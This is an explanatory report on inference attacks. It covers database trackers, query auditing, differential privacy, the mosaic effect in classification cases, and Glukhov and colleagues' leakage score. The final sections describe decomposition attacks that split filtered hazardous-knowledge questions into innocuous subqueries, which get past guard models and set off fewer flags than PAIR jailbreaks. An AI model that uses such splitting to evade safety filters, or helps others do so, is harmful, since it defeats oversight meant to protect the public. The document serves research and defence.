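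Providers also lose sight of an operation when it moves to another platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several models. In one fraud that Anthropic investigated, Claude wrote messages for fake dating profiles, another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model made the pictures. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 people talked to the fake profiles. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says no single exchange revealed the deception or how the operators made money from it. The operators may have chosen each model because it suited the job, not to hide the whole operation from its provider.

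Even when a provider can see a whole series of requests, the series may be innocent, because scientists and programmers also work in steps. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of freelancers who were building military drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. In a separate check of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

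When a user is refused and then asks for the parts of the same request, as in the Iranian case, that is better evidence of an intent to evade. It isn't conclusive, because an honest user whom a model wrongly refused may also try a smaller request.

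## Inference control in databases

People combined harmless answers from databases to deduce secrets decades before anyone tried it on a language model. In the 1970s, census offices and hospitals wanted computers to answer questions about groups of people without exposing facts about any one person. But every statistic contains some information about the records behind it. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that a user who correlates enough innocuous statistics can deduce something sensitive about an individual. *Inference control* means limiting a database's answers so that users can't deduce protected facts from permitted ones. Results in this field can be very exact, because the protected facts and the answers are mostly numbers, and one can prove what a set of numbers reveals.

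### A salary from two permitted sums

Suppose a database holds the salaries of ten employees. It will give the total for any group a user describes, provided the group has between two and eight members. The lower limit stops users from asking for one person's salary. The upper limit stops them from working it out by subtracting the total for the other nine employees from the total for all ten.

One department consists of three men and a woman. A user asks for the department's total earnings, which are 320, and then for the men's total earnings, which are 230. The database answers both questions because the groups have four and three members. The user can then work out that the woman earns 320 − 230 = 90.

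Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, put this in general form. Let A be the department and B the women in the firm. The forbidden group C contains everyone in both A and B, which is only one person. Let T contain everyone in A but not in B, which here means the department's men. If q is the total for a group, then

q(C) = q(A) − q(T).

T is an *individual tracker*, an idea Denning and colleagues took from earlier work by Jan Schlörer. The same subtraction works for counts (4 − 3 = 1), so the user can check that the department has only one woman before trusting the result.

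A *general tracker* can be used against everyone in the database, while an individual tracker works against only one person. If n is the number of records and k is the smallest group the database will answer questions about, a general tracker is any group with between 2k and n − 2k members. With ten employees and a minimum of two, that means four to six members, so the department of four qualifies.

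Say the other six employees earn 480 in total, which brings the whole firm to 800, and one of those six is the firm's only accountant. The user asks for the total of everyone who is in the department or is an accountant (five people, 395). The next question is about everyone who is outside the department or is an accountant (six people, 480). Those two answers count the accountant twice and everybody else once, so the accountant earns

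q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone) = 395 + 480 − 800 = 75.

The user can calculate the forbidden total of 800 without asking for it directly by adding the department's 320 to the other six employees' 480.

Stricter limits on group size don't help much. If the database answers only for groups of four to six, it won't answer the question about the three men. But the user can add the same two outsiders to both groups, which then have six and five members. The outsiders' salaries cancel out in the subtraction, leaving 90 again.

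A rule that allowed only groups of exactly five would make the database nearly useless for statistics, and it still wouldn't protect the woman's salary if the user could describe the right groups. The user takes the department and two outsiders, six people in all, and asks for the total salary of each group of five that leaves out one of them. Each person appears in five of the six answers, so adding the answers and dividing by five gives the total for all six. Subtracting the answer that left out the woman gives her salary.

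Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker must exist if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. For the ten employees, five classes would be enough. More varied records make a database more useful and also more likely to have a tracker. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find an individual tracker, if there was one, in at most 1,024 queries. Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had definitively studied how hard trackers are to find in real databases, but they had good reason to expect that finding them would be easy.

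They also count it as a compromise when a user learns that somebody does *not* have a certain value. By that standard, the first reply from the firm's assistant in the Cork example was a compromise, because it ruled out Bergen.

### Users with different clearances

In a *multilevel* database, users with different clearances see different data. Suppose a firm lets its clerks see a list of names with employee numbers and a list of salaries with employee numbers, but doesn't let them see who earns what. A clerk can still learn each person's salary by requesting both lists and matching the employee numbers, even though each request is within the rules.

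This is the *inference problem*, which Farkas and Jajodia surveyed in *The Inference Problem* (2002). Unlike in the salary example, the clerk sees individual records rather than totals, so a minimum group size does not prevent it. Military and intelligence agencies had a strong interest in it because they have long faced the same problem with classified documents.

A designer can catch some cases in advance by examining how the database is organised. For example, if the firm pays everyone on the same grade the same salary, hiding salaries while showing grades achieves nothing. But *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that users can also exploit patterns in the data itself. If everyone in the Bergen office happens to be on one grade, a clerk who knows this can work out an employee's salary from the city, although nothing in the database's design connects the two.

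Ordinary access controls don't address this, because they only decide whether a particular user may see a particular item. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton wrote in *Secure Databases* (1979) that even the more sophisticated controls of the time didn't account for the history of information already given out. A guard model that reads one exchange at a time has the same limitation.

### Restricting and auditing queries

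Besides limiting group size, a database could refuse questions with complicated descriptions such as "in the department or an accountant", but users can usually calculate the answers by adding and subtracting the answers to simpler questions. A more effective restriction is to divide the records into fixed blocks and answer only for whole blocks. If the department of four is one block, no sequence of questions can separate the woman from her colleagues. But then nobody can compare men's and women's pay within the department, even for a legitimate study.

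Another remedy is to record past queries and have a program, called an *auditor*, check whether a new answer would reveal a protected value when combined with earlier ones. After giving the department's total, the auditor would refuse to give the total for the men, and vice versa. Early questions, even unimportant ones, can therefore prevent later ones from being answered.

The auditor's record has to cover everyone's questions. Otherwise one employee could ask for the department's total, a colleague could ask for the men's total, and the two could subtract one answer from the other. A shared record prevents this, but the database will sometimes refuse one person's question because of what someone else asked.

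The auditor also has to know what the users know. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives an example with values that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose w, x, y and z record whether four employees are off sick, with 1 for yes, and the database has given three totals:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1.

Because each value is either 0 or 1, these equations have only one solution. The last two imply that x and y are equal, and if both were 1, the first total would be at least 2. So x and y are 0, while w and z are 1. An auditor that allowed the values to be any numbers would have found many solutions, approved all three answers, and disclosed everybody's health.

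### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor that consults the real data before deciding whether to answer can also leak information by refusing. Shmatikov retells an example by Nissim, given here with salaries. The database has told a user that three employees earn 240 in total, and the user now asks for the highest of the three salaries. If it is 100, the auditor allows the answer, because the user learns that somebody earns 100 but not who. If it is 80, all three must earn 80, so the auditor refuses to avoid revealing their salaries. Because the auditor refuses only in this case, a user who understands the rule learns all three salaries from the refusal.

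*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) avoids this by limiting what the auditor may use. A *simulatable* auditor decides whether to answer without looking at the salaries. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. In the example, three salaries of 80 would also total 240, so the auditor refuses to give the highest salary whatever the real salaries are. The user could have predicted this refusal by doing the same calculation, so it gives them no new information.

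The disadvantage is that a simulatable auditor refuses more often. If the three employees earn 60, 80 and 100, the answer would be harmless, but the auditor still withholds it.

The same leak can occur with a language model. Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant, one city at a time, whether the new office will be in Antwerp, Bergen, Cork or Dresden. If the assistant truthfully says no to three of the questions but refuses to answer the one about Cork, the employee can infer that the office will be in Cork. Instructing the assistant to refuse every question about the office's location prevents this. A filter that blocks a draft reply only when it confirms the right city would still leak the answer, because whether it blocks depends on the secret.

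### How much noise is enough

Instead of refusing to answer, a database can make its answers slightly wrong. If the department's total might be off by 20 in either direction, subtracting another inexact total from it no longer gives the woman's exact salary. But a user can ask many questions and look for data that fit all the answers, and the errors may then hide little. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim worked out how much error a database needs. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain the result in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

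Suppose n people each have a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether they have a particular illness. Each query specifies a group, and the database returns the number of members with a 1, with an error of at most E. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of guesses, one 0 or 1 per person, that fits every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true values fit.

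Dinur and Nissim proved that any list that fits is wrong about at most 4E people. Consider the group of people whom the list marks 1 but whose true value is 0. The true count for this group is 0, and the count according to the list is the size of the group. The attacker asked about this group too, and both counts are within E of the database's answer, so they differ by at most 2E. The group therefore has at most 2E people. By the same argument, the list marks 0 for at most 2E people whose true value is 1, which makes at most 4E mistakes in total.

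For n = 100 people and an error of up to E = 5, the attacker gets at least 80 of the secrets right. This attack is impractical because 100 people form 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found a fast version that needs only a number of random queries proportional to n. It gets all but E² of the secrets right, up to a constant factor, so it works when E is well below √n. In a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100. An attacker could therefore recover nearly everyone's secret from counts that are never wrong by more than a small fraction of 100, even though most people would consider those counts vague.

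These attacks also work in practice. Cohen and colleagues report that such attacks reconstructed data protected by Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent them. In 2018 the US Census Bureau demonstrated an attack on a larger scale, which led it to change how it protected the results of the 2020 census.

Larger errors stop the reconstruction but don't guarantee privacy. A database could pick half of its records at random and base all its answers on those. No attacker could learn the secrets of the people left out, and the sampling errors would be large enough to defeat the fast attack. But the answers might reveal everything about the people in the sample.

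### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* starts from a guarantee and works out the noise from that. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), under the name ε-indistinguishability. Take two databases x and x′ that are identical except that one also contains a particular person's record. Let M be the procedure that produces the noisy answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

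Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

One person's record can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1. The number ε is the *privacy loss*, and whoever runs the database sets its limit.

The noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the question, which is how far one person's record could change the true answer. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. For a total of salaries capped at 150, it is 150. Dwork and colleagues showed that it is enough to add random noise with probability density proportional to

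exp(−ε|y| / sensitivity),

where y is the amount added. The average size of this noise is the sensitivity divided by ε.

With ε = 1, each salary total would be off by 150 on average. If the user subtracted the men's total from the department's, the result would be 90 plus an error averaging 225, which is too large to reveal much about the woman's pay. An error of 150 would also make the department's total of 320 nearly useless. In a firm of 10,000 people, though, the same error in the total would change the average salary by only 0.015. Differential privacy can therefore give useful statistics about large groups, but not about four people.

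Differential privacy hides what one record contributes, whatever else the attacker knows, but it doesn't hide the facts about the population that a study is meant to find. In a revised version of their paper, Dwork and colleagues (2016) imagine an attacker who knows that Alice smokes. The attacker learns from a differentially private study that smoking is strongly correlated with lung disease, and concludes that Alice is at high risk. This doesn't violate the definition, because the attacker would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had not been in the study.

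When a database answers several questions, the privacy losses add up. If it answers k questions with separate random noise and losses ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ, the loss for all the answers together is at most

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

The proof relies on the noise in each answer being independent, which makes the probability of a set of answers the product of the separate probabilities. One person's record can change each of these by a factor of at most e^εᵢ, and multiplying the factors adds the exponents. So the two salary questions, with a loss of 1 each, have a combined loss of 2. Dwork and colleagues extended the guarantee to users who choose each question after seeing the previous answers.

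The designer can therefore treat ε as a budget, and the database has to stop answering when it is used up. If a total of 1 is split equally across 100 questions, each gets 0.01, and the noise in each salary total grows from 150 to 15,000. Steinke, in *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022), points out that the designer has to make a value judgement about which parts of the system deserve more of the budget.

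The budget covers more questions if the designer accepts a small probability δ that the bound fails. In *Composition Basics* (2022), Steinke gives a formula under which the noise only has to grow with the square root of the number of questions. For 100 questions with a loss of 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total loss of 10, while the formula gives about 5.8 if δ is one in a million.

### What carries over to language models

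The rule that losses accumulate seems to apply to language models, at least as a warning. The office example fits Steinke's claim that the greatest risk to privacy comes from attackers who combine pieces of information, possibly from different sources, so one can't judge each release alone.

Outside knowledge also matters in both settings. The employee who worked out Cork relied on knowing what a new office needs, just as the user of the sickness records had to know that the values were 0 or 1.

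Colluding users create the same problem for a chatbot provider as for a database auditor. If two people each have a privacy budget of 1 and pool their answers, their combined privacy loss can reach 2, so only a common budget is secure. A common budget would be hard to run for a chatbot because questions from millions of strangers would quickly use it up. One person can also look like many, as did the malware developer who opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation.

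The comparison works best for a system like the firm's assistant, which answers from a fixed set of records and has one known secret to protect. It is much weaker for a general chatbot that has to avoid helping with, say, a weapon. The chatbot's model has no table with one row for each dangerous fact. It may have learned the same fact from thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would change little. Differential privacy would not hide such a fact, because it protects what is specific to one record and lets general knowledge through. Dangerous technical knowledge is usually general, closer to the link between smoking and lung disease than to Alice's diagnosis.

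A database designer can also list the secrets in advance, such as salaries, and the auditor can check whether each answer would reveal them. AI providers have no agreed list of harmful conclusions, and the same conclusion may help one user commit a crime and another do an ordinary job.

Finally, the auditor and the noise formula both require numerical answers. An auditor can work out what three totals imply by solving a set of equations, but nobody can calculate everything that follows from three paragraphs of prose. The noise formula depends on an answer's sensitivity, which is easy to work out for a sum but has no obvious meaning for an explanation. Random error, which averages out in a large firm's salary total, may mislead someone who asked for an explanation.

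## The mosaic effect in classified information

Governments face the inference problem with documents, which usually have no sums to check. An agency may be willing to publish any one of a hundred facts but not want an opponent to have them all together. In the *mosaic effect*, pieces of information that are harmless individually reveal a sensitive fact when combined. The term *mosaic prompts*, for split requests to a language model, uses the same metaphor. American agencies have often relied on this idea to keep harmless-looking material secret, and critics object that the same argument could apply to almost any fact.

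### Classifying a collection

In the United States, the president sets most secrecy rules by executive order. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that none of them reveals alone and that meets the ordinary standards for classification.

Under the ordinary standards, information can be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it. An authorised official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the official should leave the information unclassified, although nobody can enforce that rule in court.

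The order remains in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, issued new appeal procedures under it in August 2026, described in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

The three lists of cities in the Cork example would meet one of the conditions, because they identify the new office's city only when combined. Whether a government could classify them would depend on the damage an opponent could do by knowing the city.

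### One piece must be secret

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at a nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought that officials should not classify collections of unclassified items. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), written under an earlier executive order, he argued that an opponent who can obtain the items can also put them together. He therefore thought that classifying the government's own compilation protects nothing and makes people take classification less seriously.

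Quist relied on what nuclear officials called the keystone principle, under which at least one part of any classified information must itself be classified. If a set of unclassified items reveals a secret, officials have therefore wrongly left one of the items unclassified and should classify it. Quist made an exception for collections to which an expert has added something, such as a judgement about which figures are reliable, because officials can classify the addition in the ordinary way.

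If the firm in the Cork example kept the list of building permits secret, the other two lists would still narrow the choice to Antwerp and Cork. An outsider's chance of guessing right would be one in two instead of one in four, and the manager refitting the Bergen office could no longer look up permits. Withholding a key piece can therefore leave much of the secret exposed and still inconvenience people who had no interest in the secret.

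Quist also offered an argument from arithmetic. If releasing an unclassified item does no damage, then releasing any number of them does no damage, because a sum of zeros is zero. But this assumes that the damage d from two items a and b is simply

d(a and b) = d(a) + d(b),

and the mosaic effect is the claim that it can be larger. In the salary example, neither total revealed what the woman earned, but subtracting one from the other did.

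Quist's first argument is stronger, but it depends on whether an opponent could collect the pieces. That was the dispute in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), which Quist recounts. A reporter had requested resource ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units, and under an Army regulation, a single unit's rating was unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings, pointing out that different people could ask for one unit each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such requests early and stopped answering them, which amounts to manual query auditing.

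The appeals court sided with the Army, largely because of statements from three generals. By then the Army had also changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units, broadly in line with the keystone principle.

### Halkin v. Helms

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued government officials. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international messages without warrants. The government refused to confirm or deny that it had any particular plaintiff's messages. It invoked the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence from a lawsuit to protect national security.

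A Senate committee had revealed that agencies had put about 1,200 Americans on NSA watchlists and that the NSA had distributed some 2,000 reports. The plaintiffs argued that a yes or no about their own messages would add nothing dangerous to what was already public.

Judge Robb, writing for the appeals court, called this argument naive. Suppose a foreign government sent messages to four of the plaintiffs, two by one cable route and two by another. If it learns that the NSA has only the first two messages, it can infer which route the agency monitors. Robb compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces.

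The court held that judges owe such claims of privilege the "utmost deference" and need only find a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The judges read the government's secret statements but did not let the plaintiffs' lawyers see them. They upheld the privilege in full, even for a programme about which the trial judge had ordered the government to answer because so much about it was already known. Without an answer, the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted their messages, so their interception claims failed.

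Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, read the same secret statements as Robb's panel and accused it of a "willing suspension of disbelief". He noted that the government had already admitted in another lawsuit that the NSA had acquired six of one man's messages. Robb had answered that the government may find disclosure acceptable in one case and not in another. The inference about cable routes is sound, but outsiders can't tell how much a foreign government still had to learn, and two judges with the same evidence disagreed about that.

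### CIA v. Sims

Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA funded research on controlling human behaviour under the code name MKULTRA. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part, many without knowing who was paying. In 1977, the lawyer John Sims and the doctor Sidney Wolfe requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records with some exemptions.

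The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts, along with the names of 59 institutions that had agreed to be identified. It withheld the names of all the researchers and of 21 institutions. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the agency in 1985. The case concerned a law protecting "intelligence sources and methods", not classification by compilation, but the reasoning was similar. The Court held that the CIA could withhold an institution's name because someone who knew the field could often use it to work out who the researchers were.

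Chief Justice Burger wrote that the CIA director's decisions deserve great deference because the director knows "the whole picture" and judges do not. In his example, a foreign government that learned the agency subscribed to an obscure but publicly available Eastern European technical journal would know what interested the CIA. He added that even explaining why something must remain secret might help a foreign intelligence service. Similarly, a database auditor's refusal to answer a query can reveal a salary.

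Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but not with such a broad definition of a source. He objected that the court had ignored the FOIA exemption for classified information, under which judges check whether the government classified the material properly. According to the Justice Department, the CIA had declassified this information years earlier, which may explain why the agency relied on a different exemption.

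### Pozen's criticism and the government's reply

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined how agencies used this argument. He considered the theory "essentially valid" but thought that agencies applied it in ways nobody could prove wrong. He explained in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that someone requesting a document can't show that no opponent anywhere has the missing pieces. An agency with a weak case therefore has good reason to use the argument. Jaffer (2010) similarly writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that governments usually offer it as an argument.

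Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the September 11 attacks, the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the press and public, arguing that scattered details might add up to something useful to terrorists. The court accepted this argument for every hearing in the category without looking at what any particular hearing might reveal.

The best reply is that an outsider can't know which piece of information would reveal a secret when combined with others. A requester or a judge sees a few documents, while the agency sees many more and has some idea of what its opponents are looking for. If the agency had to prove its case in public, it might have to reveal the secret it was trying to protect. Pozen accepts that courts should give agencies some deference for this reason.

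An agency's experience may help it recognise which facts would be dangerous together, but it can't be certain how much an opponent already knows. It should at least be able to tell a judge, in private if necessary, how someone might use the requested fact to infer a secret. The government did this in *Halkin*, where a reader can follow the inference about cable routes without knowing any secrets. A judge has much less to examine when the government claims only that the details of a deportation hearing might somehow matter.

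Pozen knew of only one FOIA case in which the government had lost on a mosaic argument, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked for summary figures on the FBI's use of search warrants that don't require immediate notice to the target. The government argued that criminals could adapt if they knew the pattern. The court did its own analysis, found this unconvincing and ordered the figures released. Pozen pointed out that the government wins most national security cases, so its record on mosaic arguments doesn't show that judges find them especially persuasive.

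Later evidence suggests that judges don't examine secrecy claims very closely. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) found that courts upheld claims under the exemption for classified information 76.2% of the time despite substandard submissions from the government. The quality of the submission made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. Not all of these were mosaic claims, and an agency can be right even if it explains itself badly. Perlin proposes requiring agencies to report probabilities. This would make vague claims easier to question, but the probabilities would be hard to check afterwards because an opponent who pieces the information together seldom announces it.

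It is also hard to measure how much unnecessary secrecy the theory causes. The government's last full count of classification decisions, for 2017, included 58,501 new decisions and 49 million that applied existing ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. Those totals don't show how many decisions involved compilations.

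The FBI once tested the theory in Operation Mosaic, which its director described in 1982. When the researcher Ryan Shapiro requested the records, the FBI first listed 28 files as responsive or possibly responsive, then said that they either did not match the request or no longer existed. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained the change.

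### Two attempts to assemble a nuclear secret

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had run a more direct test in the 1960s. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. They had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience of weapons work. The aim was to find out how far a country without nuclear weapons could get with a small team. When the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons scientists calculated the result.

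The experiment ran from 1964 to 1967 and took about three person-years of work. The public version of the laboratory's summary report has large deletions, but the laboratory's experts seem to have judged the design credible. If so, the physicists had assembled something the government considered secret from unclassified publications.

How much this proves is open to dispute. These physicists received reliable experimental results from people who already knew how to build weapons, whereas a team in another country would have had to run the experiments itself. Turning a design into a weapon also takes scarce materials and skilled manufacturing. The laboratory tried this with only one team, so the result shows that such a team could succeed, but not how often it would.

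In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had written it without a security clearance, using published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that it could suppress even public information if somebody had compiled it in a way that would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

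Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication in March 1979. He doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. The article also contained ideas he had not found in public sources, so he did not have to decide whether public facts alone could become secret when combined.

The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government, stating that the public literature did not reveal the article's main ideas. Scientists supporting the magazine said that physicists already commonly knew these ideas. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. The reports were there because officials had declassified them by mistake.

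In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, so the appeals court never ruled on its argument. *The Progressive* published the article that November. By suing, the government had also given readers reason to think that Morland was largely right, which they might otherwise have doubted.

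### Guessing what the reader already knows

Whoever holds a secret has to guess what each reader already knows, because the same document can reveal the secret to one reader and not to another. In the Cork example, any one of the firm's three lists would reveal the city to someone who had seen the other two, but not to someone who had seen neither.

Quist's answer was to assume that every reader is an expert who thoroughly knows all the related unclassified information. This assumption is sensible for public material but very hard to apply. A hundred published documents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no official can check them all. The reports on the open library shelves suggest that agencies don't always know what they have released.

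Officials find it even harder to account for what readers know privately. A canteen menu could reveal the office's new location if it named the caterer and a reader knew that the caterer worked only in Cork. Officials would have to withhold nearly everything to guard against every such reader, but if they ignored these readers, they would sometimes release the last piece one of them needed.

Obama's order tells officials to favour openness when they are in significant doubt. But judges usually defer to officials, and other ways of challenging a decision can be slow. In August 2026, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the government's final review panel, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO.

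## Measuring leakage as a change in the questioner's beliefs

When the questioner is a language model, a researcher can test what it already knows by giving it the forbidden question before it has asked anything, then giving it the same question after it has read the replies to see what changed. Glukhov and colleagues based a score on this comparison and called the score *impermissible information leakage* (IIL).

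### Two ways to win

Glukhov and colleagues call an attacker who wants a forbidden text, such as a jailbreaker, a *security adversary*. For a prompt q, let T be the set of outputs that the model must not give. The attacker's score for a reply a is

s(q, a) = 1 if a is in T, and 0 otherwise.

A model is secure if no prompt can bring this score to 1. Anyone who reads the reply can check whether the attack succeeded.

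For an inferential adversary, q is instead the question the attacker wants answered, which the model may never receive. A is the set of answers the attacker must not come to believe. The score depends on what the attacker believed before and after the exchanges, so nobody can calculate it from the replies alone.

The employee who worked out Cork fails as a security adversary but succeeds completely as an inferential one.

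The two definitions describe goals, not techniques, so one can also judge a jailbreak by what the attacker learns from it. In one example from the paper by Glukhov and colleagues, a jailbreak produced a harmless-looking reply, but the attacking model then assigned 80% probability to the right answer to the forbidden question.

### How the score works

If there is only one forbidden answer, the score is

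IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before),

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker gives the forbidden answer before and after reading the replies. The fraction is the factor by which the belief has grown. Its logarithm is zero if nothing has changed, positive if the belief has risen and negative if it has fallen. Multiplying by p_after gives more weight to changes that leave the attacker convinced. With natural logarithms, as used here, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

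The employee starts at 0.25 for Cork. Suppose the firm's records are incomplete, so that the replies leave the employee only 70% sure. The score is then

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.25) ≈ 0.72 nats.

If an out-of-date permit list misleads the employee and the belief in Cork falls to 0.05, the score is

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ −0.08 nats.

The penalty is small because the weight p_after is small too. If the probability starts at 0.25, no fall can score below about −0.09, and a fall to zero scores exactly 0. So a reply that convinces the employee that Cork is impossible scores slightly higher than one that only makes it seem less likely. This is odd, but the amounts are small compared with the score for a successful attack.

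With complete records, any single reply raises the belief in Cork from 1/4 to 1/3 and scores about 0.10. The three replies together raise it to 1 and score 1.39. The separate scores add up to only 0.29, about a fifth of that, so a tester has to score the replies as a set.

### Comparison with mutual information

The logarithm without the weight is an older measure, *pointwise mutual information*. It gives the same score, 2.20 nats, to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. But the attacker is nearly sure of the answer after the first rise and still thinks it is almost certainly false after the second. IIL scores the two rises at 1.98 and 0.02 nats.

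Glukhov and colleagues also considered comparing the attacker's accuracy before and after. They preferred a score based on probabilities because accuracy doesn't reflect changes in confidence. Simply subtracting the probabilities would also have reflected those changes, giving 0.8 for the larger rise and 0.008 for the smaller.

Ordinary *mutual information* covers every possible answer, permitted or not. For one particular set of replies, it adds up

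p_after(a) × log(p_after(a) / p_before(a))

over all answers a, and then it averages this sum over the replies that might have come back. Suppose bad records convince the employee that the new office will be in Bergen. The sum over the four cities is 1.39 nats, exactly what it would be if the employee had correctly worked out Cork. Yet the firm's secret is safe. Glukhov and colleagues therefore keep only the forbidden answers in the sum, since a provider has no reason to mind if an attacker becomes sure of a permitted one. For Cork, the employee's score is then 0.

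Measuring leakage this way requires someone to specify which answers are forbidden. The office example has one forbidden answer. If the attacker wants a harmful program, the forbidden answers include every program that would work, and nobody can list them all.

### The experiment

Glukhov and colleagues targeted a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A guard model checked its prompts and replies, and a separate classifier looked for jailbreaks. They used the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge that the guard model labelled unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The filters would have blocked any of these questions if the attacker had asked it directly.

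Two much smaller models, from the Mistral and Llama families, acted as the attacker. Each wrote two batches of three subqueries. The researchers measured the attacker's belief by reading the probability it gave to each answer option before and after the attack. They left out questions where the attacker already gave nearly all the probability to one option, and ran each attack five times.

They compared decomposition with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's replies. The table gives the average IIL with its standard error, and the average number of times per attack that the filters flagged something as unsafe.

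| Attack | Attacking model | IIL, biology | IIL, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Decomposition scored higher in all four comparisons. Three of the differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.034 (Mistral, biology), 0.0055 (Llama, biology) and 0.0004 (Llama, chemistry). The fourth, chemistry with Mistral as the attacker, had a p-value of 0.317, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Decomposition also triggered the filters less often in all four comparisons.

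The choice of questions helps explain the gap. The filters blocked every question as written, so a jailbreak that stayed close to the question was likely to be flagged, and one that moved away from it was less likely to get a clear answer. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that an attacker using decomposition can learn something from every exchange, whereas PAIR searches for one prompt that works. PAIR was also the only jailbreak they tried, and Brown and colleagues' later results suggest that a better one might have beaten decomposition.

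In 2025, Glukhov and colleagues presented a version of the paper with a larger experiment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The experiment used 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, four target models, three attacking models and an extra guard model. Decomposition again did better than PAIR on average and set off fewer flags.

The larger experiment also showed where decomposition fails. Attacking models often wrote subqueries that left out something the target needed, such as the code a cybersecurity question was about, and the target replied that it couldn't answer. Other questions asked for a single fact, so they couldn't be split into parts. In one case, the attacker's only subquery was a paraphrase of the original question.

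### The starting belief matters as much as the replies

A score of this kind requires a known right answer, which WMDP supplies, and a starting belief, which depends on the attacker. The score is very sensitive to the starting belief. If the replies leave an attacker 70% sure of the right answer, the score is 0.11 nats for someone who started at 60%, 0.72 for someone who started at 25%, and 2.97 for someone who started at 1%.

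A leakage measure should depend somewhat on the attacker, as uplift does. But because of this dependence, Mistral's higher scores in the table don't show that it was the more dangerous attacker. Glukhov and colleagues warn that their attacking models are hard to compare because they began with different probabilities.

The highest scores go to attackers that start out confident in a wrong answer. In one successful attack, Mistral first assigned 84% probability to a wrong option and only 10% to the right one. Afterwards it assigned 98.5% to the right one, which gives an IIL of 2.25 nats. An attacker that started with 25% on each of the four options could score at most 1.39, so by this measure the attack appears to have leaked more than the whole answer.

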